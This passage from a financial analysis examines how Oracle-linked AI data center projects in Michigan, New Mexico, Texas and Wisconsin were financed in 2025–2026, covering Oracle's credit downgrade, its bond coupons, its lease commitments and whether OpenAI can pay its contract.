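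The financing closed in the spring of 2026. Reports put its size at either $14 billion, which counts only the debt, or $16 billion, which includes equity. According to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund*, the project sold roughly $14 billion of bonds, and the developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone put in about $2 billion of equity, for a total of $16.3 billion. The article nevertheless calls the whole sum a debt package and adds it to the Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico loans to get "$72 billion" of debt. Without the equity, the figure is about $70 billion.

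Pimco bought about $10 billion of the bonds, or 71%. The bonds pay a fixed 7.5% and last 19.5 years. The project pays only interest for the first six years, at $1.05 billion a year, and repays the principal over the next 13. If it makes equal yearly payments over those 13 years, each will be about $1.7 billion, and the total interest will be nearly $15 billion, slightly more than the project borrowed.

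The Michigan bonds' 7.5% is expensive for debt that KBRA rated BBB. Cipher Mining, a bitcoin miner that now builds data centers, had sold $2 billion of secured notes due in 2031 at 6.125%, according to The Energy Mag's *Blue Owl Struggles to Line Up Debt*. Part of the gap comes from the length of the Michigan bonds, since investors usually want a higher rate for tying up money for two decades. But because the bonds run for nearly as long as the lease should, the Michigan project doesn't need to find new lenders around 2029, as the Vantage campuses do.

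The Next Web gives two reasons why the banks stepped back, without choosing between them. It cites the investment bank TD Cowen for the view that US banks doubted whether demand for AI computing would last, and then suggests that capital requirements and limits on exposure kept them out. On the Michigan campus, banks helped sell the debt to others. Bank of America structured the deal, while Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo advised Related Digital, so they earned fees without having to keep a large loan. This fits the second reason better, because a bank at its limit could still help sell the debt, while one that doubted the demand would have refused at any price.

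### New Mexico: the same terms, a worse result

Oracle's New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, covers 1,400 acres at Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County, and should draw about 2.5 gigawatts. The developers are Stack Infrastructure, which Blue Owl owns, and BorderPlex Digital Assets. They have talked of investing up to $165 billion there, though the loan that started construction was about $18 billion.

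According to Reuters' *Banks lend $18 billion for Oracle-tied data center project*, which relays Bloomberg's story of November 7, 2025, the banks were discussing a rate of 2.5 percentage points over SOFR for four years, with two possible one-year extensions. The Vantage loans have the same terms. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, so lenders were funding about 86% of the initial $21 billion, close to their share at Frontier.

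The four lead banks expected other lenders to commit by late November, but a banker told Octus that the deal, though largely final, might not come to market until the first quarter of 2026. Octus expected the $18 billion to include investment-grade bonds, which would have opened the deal to insurers and pension funds.

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, a lender could choose between two very similar loans, with the same tenant, margin and length. One was nearly sold by April, but the other was still hard to sell in September. The biggest visible difference between them is electricity.

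### A pipeline and an air permit

Vantage's Wisconsin campus will get power from the local utility, while Project Jupiter is meant to generate its own. Its developers first planned gas turbines and diesel generators, then switched to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn gas into electricity without burning it but still give off carbon dioxide. The campus therefore needs a gas pipeline, and the developers need a state air quality permit before they can build the power plant.

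The first problem was the pipeline, which would carry up to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day, about 0.4% of what the lower 48 states produce. Its route crosses land that New Mexico holds in trust, and Stephanie Garcia Richard, the state's elected land commissioner, refused that route in March 2026 and again on July 15. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) quotes her as writing that the project would bring "no significant benefits for state lands" and calling the burden on water and natural resources "extreme". She also objected to the emissions.

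In August the pipeline company told federal regulators that gas would start flowing on February 1, 2027, instead of August 15, 2026. Meeting that date depends on the company persuading the state to let it cross state trust land or finding a route around it. A delay of less than six months wouldn't necessarily hold up a campus due in 2028, but a third refusal from the state might.

The air permit was also slow. Opponents took the state to court, and the process stopped until September 17, when the New Mexico Supreme Court rejected two challenges, as KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reports. The ruling was a win for Oracle, but it only let the state resume considering the permit.

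### A loan at 89 to 91 cents

The next day, September 18, the Financial Times reported that the New Mexico loan was in trouble. Banks in the lending group, including Santander and Jefferies, were quoting the debt at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 金融界's retelling of the story, *硅谷巨头被曝180亿贷款危机，AI泡沫要破了？* (2026). Efforts to sell the debt to more investors had stalled, and banks held more of it than they had planned. Oracle, Santander and Jefferies didn't comment.

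At those prices, the $18 billion loan would carry a paper loss of $1.62 billion to $1.98 billion if fully drawn, or about $80 million to $100 million per bank if split evenly among twenty. The developer has probably drawn only part of the money so far, since the banks pay it out as building proceeds. But a bank that wants to sell doesn't benefit from this, because sellers customarily give buyers the discount on the undrawn part too. The buyer will later have to lend a full dollar for a claim worth 90 cents.

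A bank that keeps its share may not have to record a loss, and it will get all its money back if Oracle pays what it owes. The quotes were also private and were not prices from completed sales, so a large block could sell for less, or a patient seller might get more.

Still, 90 cents on the dollar is a large drop for a loan less than a year old. 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压* notes that healthy debt of this kind trades in a narrow range close to par. If SOFR stays at 4%, the loan is fully drawn and the borrower repays it in late 2029, someone who bought at 90 cents would earn about 10.3% a year, or 6.3 points over SOFR. If the borrower used both extensions, the return would be about 9%. Both returns are higher than those TD Cowen found in January on newer Oracle-related projects.

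The retellings disagree about why the resale stalled. 钛媒体 blames local opposition in its headline, while 金融界 and 高 connect it to worries about Oracle's borrowing and weakening credit. The dates don't settle the question, because S&P cut Oracle to BBB- in July, the same month as the land commissioner's second refusal. Neither the permits nor Oracle's credit can explain all of the trouble. The sale was already behind schedule before the first refusal in March, and if Oracle's credit were the only problem, the Vantage loans should have done just as badly. The most likely explanation is that worries about Oracle made the loan hard to sell, and then the fight over power lowered its price.

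### What the force majeure notice did

Six days after the Financial Times story, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice. A force majeure clause excuses a party from a contractual duty while an event outside its control, such as a war or flood, interferes. The party normally has to give notice soon after it learns of the problem, and may lose its protection if it waits. If the other side disputes that the clause applies, a court or an arbitrator has to rule on it.

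Oracle gave a force majeure notice on a data centre project, citing possible delays in securing power. Most of what is known about the notice comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, and BNN Bloomberg carried the story as *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). If the campus isn't running in 2028 as planned, the notice lets Oracle keep paying the lower rent that applies during development and start the full rent later. Oracle will still owe the full rent for as many years as it originally agreed.

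The same person said Oracle can't terminate the lease under any circumstances and must pay the debt costs. If both are true, the notice has much less effect than its name suggests. Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its equity during development and expects about 11% once the campus is finished. On $3 billion, that is $270 million a year rising to about $330 million, so a year's delay would reduce that year's income by about $60 million.

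The lenders' interest is much larger, at about $1.17 billion a year on a fully drawn loan at 6.5%. If Oracle has to cover it during a delay, the banks will keep receiving it, but they could be repaid later than planned. They expect new lenders to repay them around 2029, and those new lenders will want a finished campus with power and a tenant paying full rent. If completion slipped from 2028 to 2030, the borrower would need at least one of its two extension years. It would then have one to two years to find new lenders before the loan's final due date in late 2031.

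Oracle's position is odd because the contract makes Oracle itself responsible for securing power, according to Reuters' source. Oracle is asking for relief anyway, presumably on the ground that it can't control what state officials decide. Blue Owl could answer that a company that chooses to run on gas accepts the risk of not getting a pipeline, but it has made no such argument in public. Its only reported response was that the notice "does not change the financial commitments to this multi-year project."

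Oracle said that day that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule." It also said that the force majeure notice was not an exit and that both sides remained aligned, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. A company can send such a notice while still believing it is on schedule, but the investment bank RBC Capital Markets read it as a sign that Oracle's own view of the risk had changed. In May, when Oracle wanted federal regulators to approve the pipeline, it had told them that "time is of the essence" and that a delay would endanger the project's broader aims. Oracle had reasons for sounding both worried in May and calm in September.

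*Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Oracle's shares fell by more than 3% after the notice. The price of credit default swaps on Oracle rose. *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) reports that investors briefly demanded much higher yields on other data center notes with Oracle as the tenant, but that the jump had partly reversed by the end of the day. The partial recovery is weak evidence that investors thought the problem was specific to New Mexico and would not spread to every Oracle lease.

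Peck quotes Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, who thought the arrangement made sense because nobody wants to make lease payments on "a project that doesn't currently exist". Owen invests in investment-grade debt, and his point is fair for holders of Oracle's own bonds, because Oracle keeps the cash it doesn't spend on rent. A bank that lent to a project company has the opposite interest, because only rent will repay its loan.

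### New Mexico after the notice

Oracle and its partners then tried to move the permit forward. On October 16 they proposed a new design for the power plant in response to state regulators' questions and public comments. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* says the design would cut the plant's permitted emissions by about that much. A week later the company announced that it had awarded more than $994 million in contracts to New Mexico businesses (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*).

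Crews were working on the campus's cooling equipment in mid-October. Gentin's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reports that nobody had started building the power plant because the developers were waiting for the air permit. At the end of the month, neither the state's Environment Department nor the hearing officer would rule on a timetable that Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called unrealistic.

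Oracle is more careful in its footnotes than in its statements to reporters. In a footnote to one press release, it says that its projections for jobs, taxes and investment "assume the air permit and pipeline are approved, as originally planned." The state had refused the pipeline's route in March and again in July.

### Deals without Oracle

Blue Owl also had trouble with a Pennsylvania project that didn't involve Oracle. It was building a $4 billion data center in Lancaster for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and it pitched the debt to lenders for months. Business Insider found that few were interested. "We saw it. We passed," an executive at a specialty lender said in that report, as quoted by The Energy Mag. S&P rates CoreWeave B+, four steps below investment grade. An executive who arranges such debt blamed wider caution about AI borrowers with weak credit.

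Blue Owl denied that anything had gone wrong. It said it had looked at outside financing as it would for any deal, and that the project was "fully funded, on time, and on budget". That may well be true, but if Blue Owl had to pay for the building itself, it had less money for the next one. The Lancaster project was far smaller than any of Oracle's, so its size wasn't why lenders were refusing it.

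By contrast, the bond for the Hut 8 data center in Nueces County, Texas, sold at a record low margin in June 2026. A highly rated tenant had already leased the entire building and agreed to pay for taxes, insurance and upkeep. J.P. Morgan adds that the bond covered 95% of the cost, also a record for this kind of bond, so the owners can have put in only about $220 million. Investors accepted a lower margin than at Frontier even though the owners funded a smaller share of the cost.

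TeraWulf's $3.2 billion bond from October 2025 falls between the two. The company does not have strong credit of its own, but it had Google's support, and the bond's price rose within weeks.

### What separated the easy sales from the hard ones?

The table puts these deals side by side. The ratings are S&P's at the time of the deal.

| Project | Tenant | Debt | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
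| Abilene, Texas | Oracle (BBB) | $9.6 billion of loans | Not public | JPMorgan underwrote both loans alone |
| Abilene extension | Microsoft, after lenders balked at Oracle | Not public | Not public | Went ahead with the new tenant |
| Texas and Wisconsin (Vantage) | Oracle (BBB) | $38 billion of loans | SOFR + 2.5 points | Slow, but nearly all sold by April 2026 |
| New Mexico | Oracle (BBB, later BBB-) | $18 billion of loans | SOFR + 2.5 points | Resale stalled; quotes of 89 to 91 cents |
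| Michigan | Oracle (BBB) | About $14 billion of bonds | 7.5% fixed | Sold after months of talks; Pimco took about $10 billion |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | CoreWeave (B+) | Part of a $4 billion project | No deal | Lenders passed; Blue Owl calls it fully funded |
| TeraWulf, New York | Backed by Google | $3.2 billion of bonds | 7.75% fixed | Sold; price rose to 103.49 cents |
| Hut 8, Texas | Not named; high investment grade | $4.25 billion of bonds | Treasuries + 1.65 points | Sold at a record low margin |

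Whether lenders financed a project, and how cheaply, depended mostly on the tenant's credit. The project with the strongest tenant got the cheapest debt, the one with the weakest got none from outside lenders, and Oracle's fell in between. The Abilene extension and TeraWulf fit this pattern. At TeraWulf, a strong company's backing of a weak one was enough for lenders. The owners' contribution, which lenders usually care about a lot, seems to have mattered little by comparison. It was about 5% at Hut 8 and 14% in New Mexico.

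Credit ratings don't explain the differences among Oracle's deals, though. S&P rated the company BBB both when JPMorgan took on Abilene and when banks turned away from Michigan, but by the time of the Michigan deal lenders were being asked to hold more Oracle debt. John Servidea, who helps run investment-grade finance at JPMorgan, played down this concern in an article by the bank, calling concentration limits "part of the dialogue" but not yet a major worry. He may be right about AI debt as a whole, which was his subject, but the claim is harder to believe about Oracle, and JPMorgan had several of these loans to sell.

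Price matters most when lenders are willing to accept a tenant but not eager to. The Michigan project offered a fixed 7.5% and found a buyer for $10 billion of its debt, while the New Mexico project offered about 6.5% and stalled. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of price, because Michigan also had a stricter lease, no building loan to refinance in 2029, and a buyer that isn't a bank. A higher margin on the New Mexico loan would have attracted some funds, but it wouldn't have given a bank with three Oracle loans the capacity for a fourth.

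The leases are hard to compare because most are private, but Michigan and New Mexico seem to differ on when Oracle owes full rent. In Michigan, the rent starts on a fixed date, while in New Mexico Oracle can apparently delay the full rent if power is late. A careful lender would place some value on the Michigan terms. Nobody knew in November 2025 how much the difference would matter, and the banks that agreed to the New Mexico loan may have thought a two-stage rent protected them enough.

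Local opposition alone is a poor guide to whether a project's debt will sell. Opposition in Port Washington, Wisconsin, was fierce, but nearly all the debt for the two Vantage campuses sold anyway. New Mexico is different because an official with the authority to reject a pipeline the campus can't run without has done so twice, and lenders can accept public anger more easily than a missing pipeline.

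The New Mexico project may provide a better test of whether investors are wary of Oracle or of the project's power supply. If the state grants the air permit and the pipeline gets a route, but the loan stays near 90 cents on the dollar, then the banks struggled to sell the debt because of Oracle. If the price climbs back toward par, most of the discount reflected concerns about power.

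## Can Oracle and OpenAI pay?

Oracle can pay its rent today. It could probably keep paying for several years even if the new campuses earned nothing, provided it stopped buying chips. The doubts are about the period around 2029, when the Vantage loans fall due. By then Oracle should be collecting tens of billions of dollars a year from OpenAI, and investors have become less sure that it will. In November 2026 Oracle, still rated investment grade, agreed to pay 8.65% a year to borrow for 20 years, up from 6.55% in February.

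### Oracle's accounts

Oracle's fiscal year ends on May 31. As of early December, its latest results covered the three months to August 31, 2026. Most of the figures below come from those results, which Oracle (2026) published in September. The lease figure comes from EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

| At August 31, 2026, or in the quarter to that date | Amount |
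|---|---|
| Notes and other borrowings | $125.3 billion |
| Cash | $36.4 billion |
| Leases signed but not yet begun | $288 billion |
| Contracted future revenue | $664 billion |
| Operating income | $6.7 billion |
| Interest expense | $1.4 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $23.1 billion |
| Capital spending | $28.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$5.4 billion |

Oracle earned almost five times its interest bill in the quarter, which is comfortable. The last three rows show the problem. Oracle's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus its capital spending, has been negative for at least five quarters in a row and was −$23.7 billion in fiscal 2026.

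The latest quarter was also weaker than it looks. Operating cash flow included $11.4 billion that customers paid so far ahead of delivery that accountants treat part of it as a loan to Oracle. Without that money, free cash flow would have been about −$16.8 billion. Oracle can spend the prepayments now and doesn't have to repay them if it delivers, but it won't collect that money again later.

Oracle's reported borrowings were about 3.1 times its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization over the year to August. S&P warned in September 2025 that it might cut Oracle's credit rating if its own version of this ratio stayed above 4. Oracle's debt looks manageable at 3.1 times earnings, but S&P counts more than borrowings, and the reported borrowings don't yet include Oracle's largest obligation.

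### $288 billion of rent

Leases that haven't begun stay off the balance sheet. Oracle's commitments under such leases, nearly all for data centers, rose from $100 billion to $248 billion in one quarter in late 2025, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. They had grown another $40 billion by August 2026.

The leases in the $248 billion total ran for 15 to 19 years. Spread evenly over 17 years, the $288 billion comes to about $17 billion a year. At a discount rate of 7%, those payments are worth about $165 billion today. Together with Oracle's borrowings and the $30.6 billion of long-term lease liabilities already on its balance sheet, that makes about $321 billion. To keep that total at four times earnings, Oracle would have to earn about $80 billion a year before rent, interest, tax and depreciation, roughly twice what it earns now. The test is harsh because the new campuses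 are supposed to bring in that money, but it shows how much of Oracle's credit depends on buildings that don't exist yet.

A more useful test for a bank that lent against the rent is whether Oracle could pay it if the new campuses opened and earned nothing. Over the year to August, Oracle's operations produced about $31 billion of cash, excluding prepayments. That would cover the extra $17 billion of rent and leave $14 billion. According to annual report figures cited in capefearadvisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*, about $40 billion of the debt Oracle had in May falls due by May 2031, an average of $8 billion a year. Those repayments and about $6 billion a year in dividends would use up the remaining $14 billion, so Oracle could pay the rent but would have nothing left for chips.

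The actual outcome would be worse than that, because some of the $31 billion comes from AI customers who would presumably be spending less too. Still, Oracle's software support business has brought in nearly $20 billion a year for three years, an unusually steady income for a tenant of AI data centers.

### From BBB to BBB-

S&P cut Oracle's BBB rating in July 2026, after warning for a year that it might. According to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026), S&P did so because Oracle needed to spend more and more, its path to profit was uncertain, the industry was changing quickly, and it depended heavily on a few customers. The last reason very likely refers to OpenAI.

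S&P also raised its fiscal 2027 forecasts for Oracle's capital spending, from $60 billion to between $90 billion and $95 billion, and for its free cash flow deficit, from $24 billion to $42 billion, according to TMTPost's *标普下调甲骨文评级至BBB-，距离垃圾级仅一步之遥*. The spending figure was Oracle's own; in June the company had forecast up to $95 billion, and its shares fell 8.9% in after-hours trading, according to Outlook Business.

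S&P's $42 billion forecast doesn't look especially gloomy. I estimate that Oracle's free cash flow for the year would be about −$30 billion with prepayments and about −$53 billion without them, and S&P's figure falls between the two. These estimates assume that operating cash flow, excluding prepayments, grows for the rest of the year at the first quarter's rate of 44%. They also assume that Oracle spends $92.5 billion and that prepayments total $22.5 billion, the midpoints of the ranges Oracle has given.

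S&P gave the new rating a stable outlook, meaning it didn't expect to change the rating soon. But by July, bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The price of credit default swaps on Oracle was at a two-year high in November 2025 and rose again in September 2026, after the force majeure notice in New Mexico. On October 19, CNBC reported a quote of 295 basis points for five years of protection, according to EconoTimes.

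Traders often assume that bondholders would recover 40 cents on the dollar in a default. On that assumption, 295 basis points implies a default risk of about 5% a year, or 22% over five years. The true risk is probably much lower, because sellers of protection want a profit and banks with too much Oracle exposure will pay extra for a hedge. But even half the implied risk would be high for an investment-grade company.

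### How a $50 billion plan became $70 billion

On February 1, 2026, Oracle (2026) said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the calendar year, about half of it equity. It expected to sell bonds only once that year. It then sold $25 billion of bonds and $5 billion of preferred shares that later convert into common stock.

Oracle repeated in March that it expected to issue no more bonds that year. In June, Oracle (2026) again said it expected no additional debt in calendar 2026, although it now wanted to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027. It raised half of that, $20 billion, by gradually selling common stock between June and August.

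On October 28 Oracle limited its new financing from the capital markets for fiscal 2027 through 2030 to $20 billion, not counting refinancing or the $20 billion of stock it had just sold. The following Monday it filed to raise the full $20 billion, half in shares and half in bonds. *Oracle taps investors for US$20B to finance AI expansion* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) covered the filings, and the headline *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* (Ehsan, 2026) sums up the reaction.

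That reaction was slightly unfair. By announcing a limit of $20 billion, Oracle had more or less said it wanted $20 billion, and it had already said it expected to split the sum evenly between debt and equity. Lenders were also better off having the sale finished than waiting three years for it.

The bonds are harder to excuse because Oracle had told investors three times that it wouldn't sell any more bonds in 2026. Counting the November sales, it raised about $70 billion in calendar 2026, at least $20 billion more than it had planned in February. If the preferred shares count as equity, Oracle did keep its promised balance between debt and equity, raising $35 billion of each.

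The sale of new shares was costly for Oracle's existing shareholders. The company sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous Friday's closing price, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

### What the coupons mean

Oracle sold five series of notes in November.

| Due | Amount | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.0 billion | 7.000% |
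| 2031 | $1.75 billion | 7.450% |
| 2033 | $2.25 billion | 7.850% |
| 2037 | $2.5 billion | 8.000% |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 8.650% |

The notes' coupons, or fixed annual interest rates, average about 7.8%, so Oracle will pay about $777 million a year in interest.

Oracle also sold 20-year notes at 5.875% in September 2025 and at 6.55% in February 2026. The rate on its 20-year notes then rose 2.1 percentage points from February to November. As capefearadvisors points out, a coupon combines a base rate and a premium for the borrower's credit, so some of the rise could have come from higher interest rates in general.

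Higher Treasury yields can't explain most of the increase, though. The 40-year notes Oracle sold in February paid 6.85%, 1.95 points over Treasuries, so long-term Treasuries then yielded about 4.9%. To explain the whole increase, those yields would have had to reach about 7% by November, which is hard to believe when overnight rates were around 4%. If they were still near 5%, Oracle was paying about 3.6 points over Treasuries for 20 years. Hut 8's data center bond, with a highly rated tenant, had sold at 1.65 points over Treasuries in June.

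Investors who lend to a BBB- company at more than 8% may be worried about risks other than default, such as a downgrade to junk, which would force some holders to sell. Oracle had also just borrowed money it had said it wouldn't, and investors may have wanted compensation for the risk that it would do so again.

The coupons are bad news for anyone still holding the Vantage loans. Those loans pay 2.5 points over SOFR, or about 6.5% in early December, while Oracle's notes due in 2029, about when the loans fall due, pay 7%. In November 2025 a lender could earn almost two points more on the Vantage loans than on Oracle's bonds, but a year later the loans paid half a point less and still carried the risk that Vantage finishes late. The loans have collateral and their rate will rise if the Federal Reserve raises its own, but a buyer would probably want a discount.

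They also make it harder to refinance the loans with long-term bonds. If investors want 8.65% from Oracle for 20 years, they are unlikely to accept much less than 6.5% from a company whose only income is Oracle's rent. The collateral would help, and rates could fall before 2029. But at November's prices, the bonds would cost more than the loans they replace.

### The argument that Oracle is fine

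Oracle argues that it has already signed the customers, raised the money and got past its heaviest spending. It told investors in October that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027. Until then it expects to rely on advance payments, hardware that customers provide, and vendor financing, in which suppliers let Oracle pay later. On November 20 it said its contract with OpenAI was fully funded.

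Oracle's results so far support its revenue forecasts. In October 2025, Oracle planned for $18 billion of cloud infrastructure revenue in fiscal 2026 (Oracle, 2025), and it got $18.1 billion. The plan for fiscal 2027 is $34 billion. First-quarter revenue was $7.4 billion, 121% more than a year earlier, so Oracle needs an average of $8.9 billion in the other three quarters to meet the plan.

Oracle is also delivering the computers. *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's account of the September earnings call, reports that Oracle handed over 850 megawatts of capacity in the quarter, nearly three times as much as in the quarter before. Six of the eight buildings at Abilene were complete. Asked about possible delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin, chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that neither site would affect the company's forecasts for fiscal 2027. That's easy to believe, since neither was supposed to contribute much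 before the fiscal year ends in May 2027.

Oracle's steepest planned growth comes later. It expects to recognize about 13% of its contracted revenue within a year, or $86 billion, and about half within three years, or $332 billion. That leaves about $246 billion for the second and third years, or an average of $123 billion a year, compared with Oracle's guidance of $90 billion for the whole company this year. To grow that much, Oracle needs several huge campuses to open roughly on time.

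Chief financial officer Hilary Maxson said on the same call that each AI project is essentially a strong producer of free cash flow, and that once one is running, nearly all its after-tax earnings before depreciation turn into cash. This is true of any project after its chips arrive and before they need replacing. The OpenAI deal covers five years, while the leases run for 15 or more. Oracle warns in its annual report, as quoted by capefearadvisors, that lease terms "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts." So Oracle will have to find new business for each building at least twice before the lease ends, probably with new chips.

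Vantage plans to finish Frontier and Lighthouse in 2028, so Oracle should be filling both with chips at about the time it has promised positive free cash flow. Epoch AI's estimate for Frontier implies that the hardware there will cost more than $25 billion. To meet its cash flow target, Oracle will need the rest of its business to produce a great deal of cash by then, or customers and suppliers to pay for the chips first.

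Oracle and OpenAI may well be able to pay. Oracle says that by June its customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware. It booked another $30 billion of AI contracts over the summer and said they wouldn't add to the money it had to raise. This is the strongest part of Oracle's case, because it is expensive for a customer to abandon chips it has already paid for. But Oracle doesn't disclose which customers have paid, and prepayments from Meta, for example, wouldn't protect it if OpenAI failed to pay.

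The October limit is less reassuring because it covers only money from the capital markets. Oracle can stay within it and still take on more leases and debts to suppliers, which are the obligations that have grown fastest.

"Fully funded" most naturally means that Oracle has the money to build what it promised OpenAI, not that OpenAI has the money to pay for it.

### The argument that the rating is too high

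In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) accepts that rating agencies may give a company time to prove its business model, but argues that the numbers also have to make sense. In November the analyst Rod Dubitsky argued that Oracle's rating was far too high.

S&P's record gives the critics some support. A cynic would say that S&P relaxed its standard each time Oracle came close to breaching it. S&P loosened its downgrade threshold in September 2025, two months after setting it. In July 2026 it nearly doubled its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit but cut the rating by only one step.

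On a more charitable reading, Oracle's accounts are at their worst now, because it is paying for capacity that hasn't earned anything yet, and rating agencies try to judge where a company will be in a few years. Oracle also did what companies do to protect their ratings, selling $30 billion of common stock in about five months. The price was painful, but few junk-rated borrowers could raise that much from shareholders at any price. Oracle's shareholders' equity rose from $43 billion in May to $67 billion in August, before the November sale.

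Most of the disagreement is about the leases. Oracle is much too indebted for an investment-grade rating if its $288 billion of leases count as debt and the revenue meant to cover them is only hoped for, but BBB- is about right or even harsh if that revenue is nearly certain. The critics are too pessimistic about Oracle's ability to pay over the next two or three years, since it has $36 billion of cash and a profitable older business. Their case looks stronger for 2029 and after, the period that matters to the Vantage lenders.

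Oracle has hit its revenue targets but exceeded its spending plans, which should worry creditors more than shareholders. In fiscal 2026 it planned to spend $50 billion on capital projects and spent $55.7 billion.

### How much of Oracle's future is OpenAI?

In June 2025 Oracle told regulators that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. It didn't name the customer. OpenAI later said its partnership with Oracle was worth more than $300 billion over five years, an average of more than $60 billion a year.

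capefearadvisors searched for the $300 billion figure and concluded that it appears neither in Oracle's filings nor in either company's own communications. They are right about the filings, but OpenAI did publish the number, in its September 2025 announcement of new Stargate sites. What neither company has published is how much of Oracle's contracted revenue belongs to OpenAI.

If all of OpenAI's $300 billion is still to come, it makes up about 45% of the $664 billion total. Bank of America's analysts put OpenAI's share above 50% in June, when the total was $638 billion, according to Parameter. Both estimates are close to half, but the share may be falling because Oracle's newest contracts seem to be with a wider group of customers.

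Very little of the money has arrived. No customer accounted for 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI can't have contributed more than $6.7 billion. To reach the $60 billion average, its payments would have to grow at least ninefold.

### Can OpenAI pay $60 billion a year?

OpenAI can't pay that from its own revenue unless the revenue has grown extraordinarily fast. At the end of 2025, revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Even if revenue had tripled since then, all of it would go to Oracle, leaving nothing for staff, research or other suppliers.

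OpenAI doesn't expect to cover its costs soon. It has reportedly forecast negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion for 2026 through 2030. It would need to raise that money from investors and lenders, on top of what its customers pay. The shortfall averages about $56 billion a year, which is by coincidence almost as much as its average annual bill from Oracle.

Whether OpenAI can raise $278 billion depends mostly on whether investors still believe in it each year, which nobody can forecast well. It has a strong product. Magouyrk said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra, its newest model at the time, at Abilene. A company with a leading model and fast-growing sales can raise very large sums, but OpenAI has to keep doing so for five years, and one bad year in the stock market could force it to cut back.

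If OpenAI raised only half of what it needs, it would be $139 billion short. Halving its Oracle contract would save about $150 billion over five years, which alone would close the gap. OpenAI could also build fewer data centers of its own or buy less from other suppliers, but the Oracle contract is so large that it would be hard to cut spending substantially without reducing it.

### If OpenAI takes half

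The contract's terms are private. If OpenAI has to pay for all the capacity whether it uses it or not, it would have to break the contract or persuade Oracle to change it in order to pay for only half. Oracle might agree, since it would get more money from a customer paying half the bill than from a bankrupt one.

The figures in this example are invented, except for the $60 billion in annual revenue. Assume that at full use Oracle pays $9 billion a year in rent on the buildings, $24 billion for chips and other equipment as they wear out, and $6 billion for power and other costs that fall when the computers are idle. That leaves an operating profit of $21 billion, or 35% of revenue, before interest.

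| What happens | Revenue | Costs | Oracle's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI takes everything | $60 billion | $39 billion | $21 billion |
| OpenAI takes half, and the rest sits idle | $30 billion | $36 billion | −$6 billion |
| OpenAI takes half, and Oracle never bought chips for the rest | $30 billion | $24 billion | $6 billion |
| OpenAI takes half, and others rent the rest at 75% of the price | $52.5 billion | $39 billion | $13.5 billion |
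| OpenAI takes half, and others rent the rest at 120% of the price | $66 billion | $39 billion | $27 billion |

Losing half the revenue turns the profit into a loss, because most of the costs are fixed. On these assumptions, Oracle loses money if OpenAI takes less than about 61% of the capacity.

Oracle's operating income is about $27 billion a year. If the contract lost $6 billion and nothing else changed, Oracle would still have about $21 billion to cover interest of about $6.5 billion. The $21 billion is somewhat too high, because today's income includes some profit from OpenAI, but Oracle could still keep paying rent. It would also have spent about $60 billion on idle chips, if they last five years, and its credit rating would almost certainly be junk.

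How much notice Oracle gets matters as much as the cut itself. In the third row, OpenAI backs out before Oracle has ordered the hardware, and Oracle stays profitable. It would still owe rent on half-empty buildings, but rent costs less than the hardware. This is one reason lenders to the campuses are in a better position than Oracle's shareholders.

The last row matches what Oracle has recently experienced on a small scale. Magouyrk said in September that every chip whose rental contract expired that quarter had been renewed or resold for 20% more than the original price, though most were at least four years old. Oracle's chips were in use 97.9% of the time. If the market stays like that, another AI company would gladly take OpenAI's place.

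But OpenAI is most likely to cut back when demand for computing capacity is weak. If investors stopped funding OpenAI because they had lost faith in AI generally, its rivals would be short of money too, and Oracle would be trying to rent out more than two gigawatts of computers at the same time as everyone else. Oracle might be barely affected if OpenAI only lost customers to Anthropic or Google, because those companies would need the capacity.

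## Who holds the risk now, and who loses if the rent stops?

If Oracle stopped paying rent on a campus, the developer's investors would lose money first and the lenders next. Lenders have provided or promised about $80 billion for Oracle's Stargate sites. Banks arranged most of it, and since spring 2026 several have been trying to pass some of the risk to other investors. In November the Financial Times reported that Société Générale was trying to sell about $300 million of the Texas and Wisconsin debt.

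### Who holds the debt

No public register shows who owns shares of these loans. The names below come from press reports about who arranged, underwrote, bought or tried to sell them.

| Site | Debt | Reported lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and Wisconsin (Vantage) | $38 billion | JPMorgan, MUFG, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, BNP Paribas, SMBC, Société Générale and others |
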